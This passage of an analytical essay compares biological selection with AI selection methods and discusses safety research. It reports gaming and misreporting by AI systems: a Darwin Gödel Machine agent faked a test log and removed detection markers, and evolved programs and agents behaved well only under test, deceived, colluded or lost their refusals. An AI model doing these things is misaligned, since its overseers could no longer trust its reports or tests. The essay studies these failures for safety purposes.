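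Hendrycks also considers whether intelligent agents might work out for themselves that they should treat humans well. This would require that reason can discover moral truths, that AIs act on the truths they discover, and that humans benefit when they do. He thinks each condition is possible but that it would be folly to bet on all three. For example, an AI that wanted to maximize total pleasure might conclude that digital minds use space and energy more efficiently than people do. He has more hope for incentives, artificial consciences and institutions, which people would have to build deliberately.

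### Cooperation between species

Hendrycks concludes that humans and AIs would lack the "similarity, equality, and mutual interdependence" that make cooperation worthwhile. We can check this against nature, where many species cooperate with partners very different from them. Peas and other legumes feed sugars to bacteria in their roots, and the bacteria supply the plants with usable nitrogen. Biologists call this a mutualism.

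*Strategy Diversity Stabilizes Mutualism through Investment Cycles, Phase Polymorphism, and Spatial Bubbles* points out that kin selection cannot explain why one species helps another. The temptation to cheat is as strong between species as within one, and persistent cheating can turn a mutualism into parasitism. Shou (2015), in *Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms*, describes two kinds of mechanism that can prevent this. In partner choice, cooperators seek out cooperative partners and avoid cheats. In partner fidelity feedback, two partners interact for so long that a cheat suffers when its partner does badly.

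*Spatial self-organization favors heterotypic cooperation over cheating* gives two examples of how selection can favor cooperation. Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, but some also bite healthy flesh, and the larger fish learn to avoid them. Mitochondria, which supply energy inside animal and plant cells, descend from bacteria that once lived independently. They now pass from parent to offspring with the cell, so harm to the cell also harms them. This kind of feedback may be enough by itself to sustain cooperation. In *A simple plant–mycorrhizal fungal resource trade co‐evolution model explains mutualism stability*, a simulated plant and fungus traded resources stably without any way to punish cheating, under conditions where harm to one also harmed the other.

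So cooperation doesn't require two of the three things on Hendrycks' list, similarity and equality. A pea plant and a bacterium have neither, but they cooperate because each needs something from the other. His case therefore rests on the prediction that AIs will stop needing humans. That is a reasonable prediction for AIs that can run their own power stations and chip factories, but people can influence whether AIs get control of them.

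For such cooperation to last, humans would have to control something that AI systems need in order to spread and cannot get elsewhere, such as electricity, chips or permission to operate. They would also have to be able to switch systems and to tell which ones were cheating, which is hard if the systems are good at hiding it. *Free to choose* describes partner choice as depending on an "outside option", the possibility of finding another partner. A company that can't function without a particular AI system has no outside option. The system has many if a thousand other companies would run it, because humans, unlike a single plant, act separately, and an AI that one of them cuts off can look for another host.

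The rewards for cooperation would also have to reach the lineage that cooperates. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* models a host, such as an animal, and the microbes living in it. A helpful microbe's reward depends partly on how closely related the host's microbes are, because unrelated free riders can share the benefits the host provides. By the same reasoning, if one model's good behavior made people trust AI in general, badly behaved competitors would benefit just as much.

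In the Price equation, retraining works through the transmission term and leaves the fitness of non-deferential agents at 1.1, while partner choice changes the agents' fitness. If people reliably ran more copies of deferential agents, the selection term would become positive and deference would spread without retraining. Hendrycks mentions a partnership that similarly depends on circumstances. Gut bacteria help people digest food, but when antibiotics kill their competitors, the surviving bacteria can multiply out of control and make their host ill.

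### Populations of language-model agents

Since 2024 researchers have run selection experiments on agents based on language models, which can describe their strategies in words. Vallinder and Hughes had 12 agents play a game in which one gives up some of its resources and another receives twice that amount. After 12 rounds the richer half survived, and new agents devised strategies after reading those of the survivors. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those based on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Even with Claude, cooperation rose substantially in only three of five runs. In those three, the agents began by giving away at least 50% of their resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two.

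It isn't clear how much of this change was due to selection. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were often less generous, so the transmission term may account for some of the change. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) addressed this problem with a comparison in which agents died and reproduced at random.

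In one experiment, groups of 20 agents solved arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. All ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their written instructions. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, with a reworded copy of a successful agent's instructions. When the market fined wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When it charged only for the amount of text an agent produced, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although nobody had penalized accuracy. Agents that wrote less also reasoned less. With random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, so the rewording did not cause the fall.

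The agents didn't know how the market paid them and got no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. A market that charged for text might also eliminate deference without anyone intending it, because an agent that stops to ask for permission produces more text.

Whether cooperation wins also depends on the starting mix of strategies. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) asked four newer models to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each player does better in any single round by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. When the three types were equally common at the start in a population of 12, cooperative strategies took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. When eight of the 12 agents were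 aggressive and 10% of moves flipped by accident, aggressive strategies took over in 52% to 77% of runs. They would have taken over in 67% by chance alone, so these conditions mostly removed the advantage of cooperating without giving aggression a large one.

Larger groups do worse. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 people whose AI assistants played games on their behalf. Each person told their assistant to be either selfish or public-spirited, and tended to copy the choices of people whose assistants earned more. After 2,000 generations, the outcome depended heavily on how many assistants played together. Welfare is measured from 0%, the lowest total the group could earn, to 100%, the highest.

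| Game | Public-spirited share, groups of 4 | Public-spirited share, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying into a common fund | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Preventing a shared disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |

Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, since a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. This is probably only part of the explanation, because cooperating also requires a larger sacrifice in a large group. In the common-fund game, the fund doubles all contributions and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back half of its own contribution in a group of four but only about 3% in a group of 64.

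Like the robots, language-model agents can drift toward dishonesty. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that competed for contracts and revised their own strategies came to rely on deception even where honest bids could succeed. Deceptive strategies carried over to new tasks better than honest ones. Unlike the robots, which changed only because some left more offspring than others, these agents changed by reflecting on their results.

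In most of these experiments the agents could cooperate only with one another, and cooperation among AIs is not always good for people. Vallinder and Hughes give the example of agents from different firms colluding to fix prices. They leave open how to produce agents that evolve cooperation when it benefits society but refuse to collude against human interests.

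## Selecting AI systems for benevolence

Chalmers proposes to remedy evolved values by selecting for certain sorts of action, which is in effect breeding. A designer who wanted deferential AI might test each candidate in a hundred situations, such as a user asking it to stop halfway through a task, score what it does and copy the candidates with the best scores. Shepherds did much the same when they bred dogs that left the sheep alone. The designer would need to recognize deference but would not have to know how it works inside the machine.

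### The breeder's equation

Animal breeders have a simple formula for how quickly this works:

R = h² × S

The selection differential, S, is how far the chosen parents exceed the population average. The heritability, h², is the fraction of that advantage that their offspring inherit. The response, R, is the resulting rise in the average from one generation to the next.

Suppose that 100 AI agents average 50 points on a test of deference, and that the designer copies the top five, which average 70. S is then 20. If the heritability is 0.3, R is 6 and the next generation averages 56. The parents owed the other 14 points to luck, such as getting easier questions, and they can't pass luck on. (In the Price equation, the selection term is 20 and the transmission term is −14.)

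More accurate measurement speeds up selection. A heritability of 0.3 means that luck accounts for 70% of the variance in scores. If the designer averages ten tests per agent, the variance due to luck falls to a tenth and heritability rises to about 0.8. Copying the top 5% then raises the average score by about 10 points per generation instead of 6, even though the top agents' scores are closer to the average than before.

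But R is a gain in the test score. Benevolence increases with it only if the inherited differences that raise the score also make agents more benevolent. If those differences don't affect benevolence, it stays the same, and if they make agents less benevolent, it falls as scores rise.

### Foxes that approach people

The best-known attempt to breed animals for their conduct toward people began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev set out to domesticate the silver fox, a color variant of the red fox. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) reports that he started with 30 males and 100 females from Soviet fur farms, and bred the foxes that reacted with the least fear when someone put a hand into their cage. According to *Human Social Evolution*, he selected about the tamest 10% of each generation. Within roughly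 ten generations, the foxes were seeking people out.

Selection for tameness seems to change more than outward behavior. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* describes a comparison between ordinary Finnish farm foxes and descendants of a line that breeders had selected for tameness for more than 30 generations. The tame foxes accepted food from a person's hand more willingly and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood, before and after someone caught and restrained them. Crosses between the two kinds fell in between, which suggests that the difference was inherited. Each group had fewer than 20 foxes, but the cortisol result is valuable because the breeders had selected the foxes for their behavior, not their hormones.

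Lord and colleagues dispute most of the popular account, in which Belyaev turned wild foxes into something like dogs, and floppy ears, curly tails and white patches appeared as by-products of tameness. Farmers on Prince Edward Island in Canada had been breeding foxes since the late 1800s, and in 1928 a promoter of the fur trade supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry. The island's foxes were unusually friendly, and a 1922 photograph shows the same promoter holding one in his arms. Some of the island's foxes already had white patches or floppy ears. In Belyaev's experiment, ears were slow to stand up in 0.23% of the selected foxes and 0.17% of the unselected ones. Larger differences, such as curled tails in 9% of selected foxes and 1% of unselected ones, could be due to chance in such small breeding populations.

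A reply, *Defining the Domestication Syndrome*, accepts some of these points about the foxes' origins but argues that the critics' criteria are too strict because they exclude features that nearly all domestic animals share. Neither side denies that selection made the foxes tamer.

A designer can select for benevolence only if some candidate AI systems already show a little of it. Belyaev made tameness common among his foxes by breeding from those that already had some. When he tried the same thing with wild river otters, few of them bred in captivity and he gave up. Breeders in Russia also produced an aggressive line of foxes, and *Fear and Foxes* raises the possibility that, if the founders were partly tame, this line shows how quickly selection can undo tameness.

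### Hens, and what to select

Belyaev could judge foxes one at a time because a fox's reaction to a hand depends mostly on the fox. A hen's egg production also depends on her cagemates, because hens in a shared cage peck one another, sometimes fatally. *Shifting the Level of Selection in Science* explains that the most productive hens are also the most aggressive. A farmer who breeds from the best layers therefore also selects for aggression, and total egg production can fall.

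In an experiment that began in 1982, the geneticist William Muir tried selecting whole cages of hens instead. He housed each family of White Leghorns, the offspring of one father, in a shared cage and bred from the whole family or from none of it (*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, 1996). Each cage held nine birds, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects*. Annual mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Average survival rose from 169 to 348 days, and eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237. Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation.

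Hens from an unselected line had a mortality of 9.1% when kept alone, so the selected hens survived about as well in groups as ordinary hens did alone. Muir suggested that farmers might no longer need to trim the beaks of such birds to limit damage from pecking.

Since the unselected hens lived in different cages, this comparison can't rule out every other cause of the improvement. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) describes a more direct test, which selected single birds and whole groups from the same original stock. Selecting single birds reduced survival, and the resulting hens laid fewer eggs and pecked one another's feathers extensively. The hens from selected groups had almost perfect plumage and few or no deaths.

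Selecting whole cages of hens can reduce mortality faster than the breeder's equation predicts, because a hen's genes affect her cage mates as well as herself. Ordinary heritability leaves out those effects on others, but group selection makes use of them. *Genetic parameters for social effects on survival in cannibalistic layers* puts the heritability of mortality in hens at between 3.2% and 9.9%. At 5%, the equation predicts that parents that beat the average by 20 points would improve the next generation by one point. In the group-selected line, the offspring at first improved by more than their parents' advantage over the average, which implies a heritability above 100%.

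Muir and colleagues estimated those effects in Japanese quail, which they kept 16 to a cage and selected for weight. The genetic variance in a bird's effect on its own weight was 24.6, and the covariance between that effect and its effect on each of its 15 cage mates was −1.2. If unrelated birds share a cage and a breeder picks the heaviest, the gain is proportional to 24.6 minus 15 × 1.2, which is 6.6, so harm to cage mates cancels nearly three-quarters of the progress.

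In the experiment, the researchers ranked each quail partly by how its relatives did. They housed one line in cages of half-siblings and the other in mixed cages. In the half-sibling cages, a bird that harmed its cage mates lowered its own ranking, because their results counted towards it. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per breeding cycle in the half-sibling line, with 6.6% mortality, and by 0.13 grams in the mixed line, with 8.5% mortality. The researchers calculated that basing only 20% of the selection on group performance would produce nearly the best possible result.

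An AI designer would face the same choice. Suppose several agents share a computing budget, and the designer copies whichever agent finishes the most tasks. The winners may include agents that took computing time from the others. Scoring the whole team would remove that advantage. But a team of AIs could cooperate well at the expense of people, just as Muir's hens got on with one another but may not have treated farmers any differently. To select for benevolence toward humans, the designer would have to count humans as part of the group, for example by copying the systems that leave their users and bystanders better off, though this is much harder to measure than egg production.

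### High scores without the intended trait

Whatever unit the designer selects, evolution may find a way to score well that the designer did not intend. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures, and many of them are examples of this.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of blocks and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. He hoped they would develop legs or snakelike movements, but they became tall and rigid and picked up speed by falling over.

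GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty software, scores each candidate by how many tests it passes. When researchers gave it a sorting program to repair, it made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests because an empty list has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and every candidate then got a perfect score.

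A third case is closer to the problem of selecting for benevolence. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune wanted to evolve neural networks that could learn which objects were food and which were poison. They randomly changed which objects were which in every generation, so that the networks would have to learn them afresh. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored what the objects looked like. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so a network could score perfectly by treating each object as the opposite of the last one. An AI system could look considerate for an equally poor reason. For instance, if all the test requests it ought to refuse had similar wording, it could pass by responding only to that wording.

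Lehman and colleagues chose the best of 90 submissions, so we can't tell from their collection how often such surprises happen. They think digital evolution probably surprises people most often because researchers select for something other than what they meant to. The researchers solved most of these problems once they noticed them. Sims could see his creatures fall over just by watching them. But a designer might not be able to tell by watching an agent whether it cares about people or only about its score.

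### Good behavior only during tests

A candidate can also have the trait the designer is trying to eliminate but show it only outside the test. This happened when Charles Ofria was studying how self-copying programs evolve when mutations are frequent. To see how the programs coped with harmful mutations, he wanted to stop them from getting any faster at replicating. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment, and eliminated it if it was faster than its parent.

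Replication rates stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The programs had evolved not to replicate when they received those inputs, and once back in the main population they replicated faster than their ancestors. Lehman and colleagues compare this to an animal playing dead in front of a predator. These short programs could not understand that they were being tested. The behavior evolved because the system deleted fast mutants that also replicated quickly in the test and kept any that happened not to.

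Ofria then gave the test environment the same random inputs as the main one. This helped, but the programs got around it by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their replication. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing.

More tests would have made this harder but not impossible. A program that misbehaves half the time has only about a 0.1% chance of passing ten independent tests. One that misbehaves 10% of the time has a 35% chance, and one that misbehaves 1% of the time has a 90% chance. Repeated testing selects for rarer misbehavior. Rare misbehavior may be acceptable in a program whose only fault is replicating too fast, but a powerful AI system might need only one opportunity to do serious harm.

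Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and eliminating, during the experiment, any program that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. Developers could similarly monitor AI systems in use and withdraw those that misbehave. This would be riskier than in Ofria's case, where a misbehaving program could at worst spoil an experiment.

Belyaev's foxes were unlikely to evolve to be tame only during tests, because a farm fox gains nothing by being fearful when nobody is testing it. Ofria's programs, however, had more offspring if they were fast outside the test. Designers should therefore be most suspicious of good test results when bad behavior would benefit an AI system outside the test, as taking resources from other agents or from people often would.

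Current AI systems can recognize tests in a fuller sense. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested shaped a choice in 43% of audit transcripts for its model Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema says the company gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behavior. Watching systems in use, as Ofria did, may also be getting harder. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), pre-release tests indicate that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

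### Bostrom's assessment

Nick Bostrom considered artificial evolution in *Superintelligence* (2014) as one possible answer to what he called the value-loading problem, which is how to get an AI to pursue the goals its makers want it to pursue. *Superintelligence 20*, a reading-group guide to the book, gives the hopeful argument that humans evolved to have values that humans find desirable, so it might not be too hard to select digital agents with desirable values. But any species that evolved to have values would probably approve of its own, which weakens the argument.

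Bostrom rated this as one of the less promising methods. His main objection was that a powerful search may find a design that meets the formal criterion but not the intentions behind it. A criterion that captured everything people care about would avoid this, but writing one is the problem that evolution was supposed to solve. He also thought the method was dangerous because designers would have to run the candidates to evaluate them, including the ones that turn out badly. If the candidates were anything like human minds, the process might also create and discard vast numbers of beings that could suffer.

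The main objection is a little too strong. Belyaev bred friendly foxes without writing down a formula for friendliness. People can likewise recognize kindness without being able to define it, and they could select AI systems on that basis. Judging 100 candidates in each of 500 generations, at one minute each, would take one person about 830 hours. That is feasible, although a minute is a short time to judge a candidate's character. But a person's judgment is also a score, and a candidate can score well by only seeming kind.

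The danger of running bad candidates is harder to address, and it grows with their abilities. A capable AI system that fails its test could do more harm than a fox that bites a glove.

### Evolving morality through cooperation

Some writers hope that AI systems could evolve morality even if nobody selected them for it, because cooperation would benefit them. J. Storrs Hall expects self-improving AI systems to compete with one another, and proposes looking for traits that would survive the competition and also lead the systems to treat people well. His candidates are self-interest, long planning horizons, knowledge, an understanding of how ethics evolves, and guaranteed honesty. Hall includes self-interest because he thinks a creature with no interests of its own is difficult to punish, so others can't easily hold it to its agreements.

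Mark Waser argues that sufficiently intelligent minds would become cooperative because cooperation serves them better. He would let AI systems form their own goals, as long as they did not force anyone into a life that person would object to. András Kornai draws on the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that any rational agent is logically committed to respecting the freedom and well-being of others. Kornai suggests that AI systems that respected this principle would outcompete those that did not.

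Chalmers discusses a related idea from Kant. If a fully rational being is also fully moral, an intelligence explosion might lead to a "morality explosion". But he leans toward Hume's view that a system with any level of intelligence can have any values.

These proposals have one advantage over breeding for a test score. If good conduct is rewarded everywhere, an agent gains nothing by behaving differently when someone is testing it. It may even do worse than an agent that is considerate by habit, because it has to work out when it is being watched. But Ofria's programs show that this disadvantage can be small.

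An AI system may gain more by appearing to cooperate and cheating whenever it is safe than by actually cooperating. The incentive to treat others well also weakens when one side becomes much more powerful. Psychologists have found that people who feel powerful tend to value the less powerful less and to feel less distress at others' suffering. Guaranteeing that AI systems are honest would prevent the cheating, and inspecting how they work might make that possible. But the systems would have a reason to accept inspection only as long as they needed the people inspecting them.

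Designers could still borrow from this approach by evolving AI systems under partner choice, where people can refuse to deal with dishonest systems. The resulting motives might outlast those conditions, as the human taste for sugar has outlasted scarcity. An AI system that had evolved to deal honestly with people could keep doing so after it stopped needing them, at least until selection under the new conditions favored other behavior.

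## Evolutionary methods in current AI development

Developers make today's leading AI systems by training a single large neural network, mostly with gradient descent, rather than by selective breeding, which Belyaev used to produce tame foxes. They use evolutionary search for related tasks, such as improving programs, redesigning the software that surrounds a trained model, and finding good ways to merge several models into one. Researchers have also begun to apply evolutionary search to the weights themselves.

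### Gradients and random variation

A language model begins as a network with random weights. During training, it predicts the next word in a piece of text, and the computer measures the error. A procedure called backpropagation then calculates how a small change to each weight would affect that error. The computer adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats the process with more text. Unlike evolution, this process gradually improves a single network, without a population or offspring.

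Evolutionary search doesn't use backpropagation. It changes a network's weights at random and scores the new version. For a network with a billion weights, backpropagation calculates a correction for every weight with only a few times the computation needed to run the network once, while testing a random variant produces a single score. This is the main reason nobody uses evolution to train large language models from scratch. But evolution doesn't need an error that changes smoothly as the weights change, as backpropagation does. It needs only a score, so it suits things that either work or don't, such as computer code.

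After this first stage, developers usually fine-tune the model by reinforcement learning, which does involve something like selection. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to the same question. The computer subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right answer gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. The computer then adjusts the weights to make answers like the right ones more likely. This selects among one model's answers rather than among competing models. Chalmers would class it as machine learning, although it gives designers the same indirect control as evolution and can likewise produce goals that differ from the score.

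### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary system for improving computer programs, in May 2025. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a division of labor in which a person defines what counts as better and the system works out how to get there. It runs like this:

1. The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores.
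2. The system draws a parent program from its database, along with a few other programs to serve as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the parent.
4. The computer applies the edit and runs the new program through the user's tests. It can start with easy tests and drop programs that fail them.
5. Promising programs join the database, which keeps good programs of several kinds so that the search doesn't settle too early on one approach.

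Here a language model reads the code and suggests a change that might help, whereas the walking robot's program changed at random. Selection still matters, since the model did worse with the same amount of computation when Novikov and colleagues instead asked it to improve the same initial program each time.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's process as a loop that "mimics natural selection" and calls the user's evaluator the fitness function. A person writes that function, so the designer controls the selection. Writing it can be hard even in mathematics. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

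The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method of the previous 56 years. On more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centers that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. The rule adds up a few ratios of processor and memory use and has no values, so Chalmers's warning doesn't apply to it.

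AlphaEvolve also slightly sped up the training of Gemini, the model that writes its edits. It made an important calculation in that training 23% faster, which cut total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues called such gains moderate and said that each round of improvement took months. If every round cut training time by 1% and nothing else changed, halving it would take about 70 rounds.

*AlphaEvolve* (2026), a Google DeepMind update from May, calls the system a core component of Google's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. The system became generally available to cloud customers in July, according to a post by Google's Anant Nawalgaria. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

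### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In the Darwin Gödel Machine (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the candidates are AI agents that rewrite their own code. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that would rewrite itself only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine uses tests instead.

The experiment began with one coding agent, which consisted of a language model and a program that gave it instructions and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. Evolution changed the program but not the model.

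Each round, the system picks a parent agent from an archive. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has, but never reaches zero. The parent reads its test logs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code, which creates a new agent. That agent attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents get a longer test. The system archives every agent that runs and can still edit code, and discards the rest.

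Zhang and colleagues ran this for 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of faults in real Python projects, and for another 80 on Polyglot, a set of programming problems in several languages. They then tried the best agents with other models and on the problems the agents hadn't evolved on.

| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, evolved on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, evolved on Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
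| SWE-bench, evolved on Polyglot | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| Polyglot, evolved on SWE-bench | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| SWE-bench, model switched to o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| SWE-bench, model switched to Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The improvements were practical, such as replacing a few words in a file without rewriting all of it, or making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. In two comparisons, progress soon tapered off when the original agent made all the modifications, and one bad change made later progress harder when the system kept only the latest agent. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored worse than their own parents. A search that always built on the current best agent would have abandoned them.

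This system fits Chalmers's phrase about maximizing reproduction better than AlphaEvolve does. Parent agents write their own offspring, and an agent that can no longer edit code leaves none, so selection literally favors fertility. But agents can't decide to reproduce, because a fixed outer program that they cannot modify picks the parents and runs the tests.

Zhang and colleagues mention a preliminary attempt to use the Darwin Gödel Machine against hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Sakana AI, the Japanese company that helped build the system, reported in its 2025 announcement that one agent had produced a false log showing that it had passed tests it never ran. The log became part of the text the agent worked from, so it carried on as if its code were correct. The researchers then scored agents on whether they avoided such fabrications, using markers in the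 logs to detect them. In some cases an agent removed the markers, against explicit instructions, and the detector falsely reported success.

I would be a mistake to treat these as the same failure.

The false log may have been an ordinary hallucination that misled the agent too. Removing the markers satisfied the criterion by destroying the evidence, much as a program in the previous section deleted the files of correct answers.

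### Successors in 2026

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes several later systems. The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. An agent that scores 40% but whose descendants average 50% could therefore rank above one that scores 45% but whose descendants average 42%. Cattle breeders similarly judge a bull by his daughters' milk. Another system, Live-SWE-Agent, changes its own tools while working on a task.

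According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents makes the procedure for modifying agents editable too, so the system can improve how it improves, and this has brought gains in more than one domain. The designer has less influence over which variants arise, but the criterion for selecting them stays the same as long as the designer still sets the tests. An agent that could also rewrite the tests would be close to what Ray wanted for his organisms, the freedom to invent their own fitness functions.

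### Evolving models and their weights

Evolution can also combine finished models. Takuya Akiba and colleagues at Sakana AI used it to search for how much of each parent model to use in each part of a new one. By mixing a Japanese-language model with models trained for mathematics, they produced a model that could do mathematics in Japanese. Evolution found only the proportions for mixing the parents, which had already learned their skills by gradient descent.

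Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, instead applied selection directly to the weights of language models with up to eight billion of them. In each round, the computer makes 30 variants of a model by adding a little random noise to every weight, and scores each variant on a task. It then updates the original:

new weights = old weights + α × average of (Z × noise)

Here α sets the size of the step, and Z is how many standard deviations a variant's score lies above or below the average. Suppose there are only two variants, with noise of +0.4 and −0.2 on a certain weight, and the first scores higher. Their Z values are +1 and −1, so the average of noise times Z is (0.4 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.3, and the weight rises by 0.3 × α. This is quite different from breeding, because no variant survives the round, and each one's score only determines how far the next model moves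 toward or away from it.

The main test was a puzzle called Countdown, in which the model must reach a target number by arithmetic, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. Averaged over seven models, accuracy rose by 36.4 percentage points with evolution strategies and by at most 21.4 with reinforcement learning. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with evolution strategies, and to no more than 0.5% with reinforcement learning. Evolution strategies worked with only 30 variants, which is surprising because earlier researchers had used populations of 10,000 or more on far smaller networks.

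In a second experiment, models trained with evolution strategies cheated less than those trained with reinforcement learning, even though evolution readily exploits a badly chosen score. Qiu and colleagues rewarded a model only for giving answers of the right length. With little or no penalty for straying from the original model, reinforcement learning sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols. Evolution strategies never did, even without a penalty. They suggest that evolution strategies favor regions of good solutions, because a trick that works only for one exact set of weights fails in most of the noisy variants. This is plausible, but it would not rule out tricks that tolerate noise, and the experiment covered only one model and one simple reward.

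*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds that evolution strategies improve a model's first answers and, unlike GRPO, do not narrow the range of its answers. A model trained this way is therefore more likely than a GRPO-trained model to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. Larger models also need smaller populations. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) finds that the two methods reach similar accuracy but change the weights differently. Reinforcement learning was still the main way to fine-tune language models when Qiu and colleagues wrote, and every model in their experiments had already learned language by gradient descent.

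### What happens to safety

An agent that improves itself at one task may get worse in ways that nobody is measuring. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) examines this in agents that changed their model, memory, tools or workflow (the sequence of steps they follow). The clearest before-and-after figures come from requests to write malicious code. One agent had saved summarized lessons from its earlier programming work in its memory. Another used a workflow that a search program had optimized for coding. The last column gives the result after the researchers added a simple written instruction, such as telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules.

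| What changed | Measure | Before | After | With added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Attack succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Attack succeeded | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

The search tried different workflows for 20 rounds and kept the one that did best on coding problems. That workflow looked harmless. It generated three solutions independently and combined them, tending to favor the most detailed one. This preference is sensible for an ordinary programming task, but the most detailed response to a malicious request is often the most dangerous. Refusals added nothing to the score, so selection could remove them by accident, just as the market that charged for text removed accuracy.

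Memory can make an agent unsafe even without selection among agents. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent behaved steadily for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had become much less safe, because it had learned to associate refunds with good ratings. Shao and colleagues also gave seven leading models invented histories of past successes in sales, service, medicine and finance. Several of them, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then chose actions that had been rated well before but harmed the user or the business in more than 60% of cases. In one case, a medical agent told someone who had been shot to take deep breaths. Without the histories, none of the models did anything unsafe. The researchers wrote the histories to contain a tempting shortcut, so the 60% figure doesn't measure how often such shortcuts arise in ordinary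 use.

Models that retrained themselves also became less safe. Some invented coding exercises and learned from solving them, and their safety declined gradually even though the exercises were harmless. An agent trained to operate a computer stopped refusing harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing sites. For one small model, extra safety training afterward raised the share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training.

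The results on tools are weaker evidence of decline because they have no comparable starting point, and the agents may have been just as careless before they acquired any tools. When agents built a tool for one task and reused it in a riskier one, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. When they considered adopting public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, even the most careful model refused only 7.28% of the time. Telling it to check for safety first raised its refusal rate to 69%.

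"Self-evolving" is a loose term for most of these systems, since a single agent that learns from experience has no competitors. In the Price equation, its changes belong to the transmission term. Even if a designer selects carefully for deference, the chosen agent can therefore lose it afterward. The memory and workflow results show that this can happen without any change to the model's weights, because changes in the surrounding software were enough to alter what the agent would do.

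### Evidence of a drive to survive

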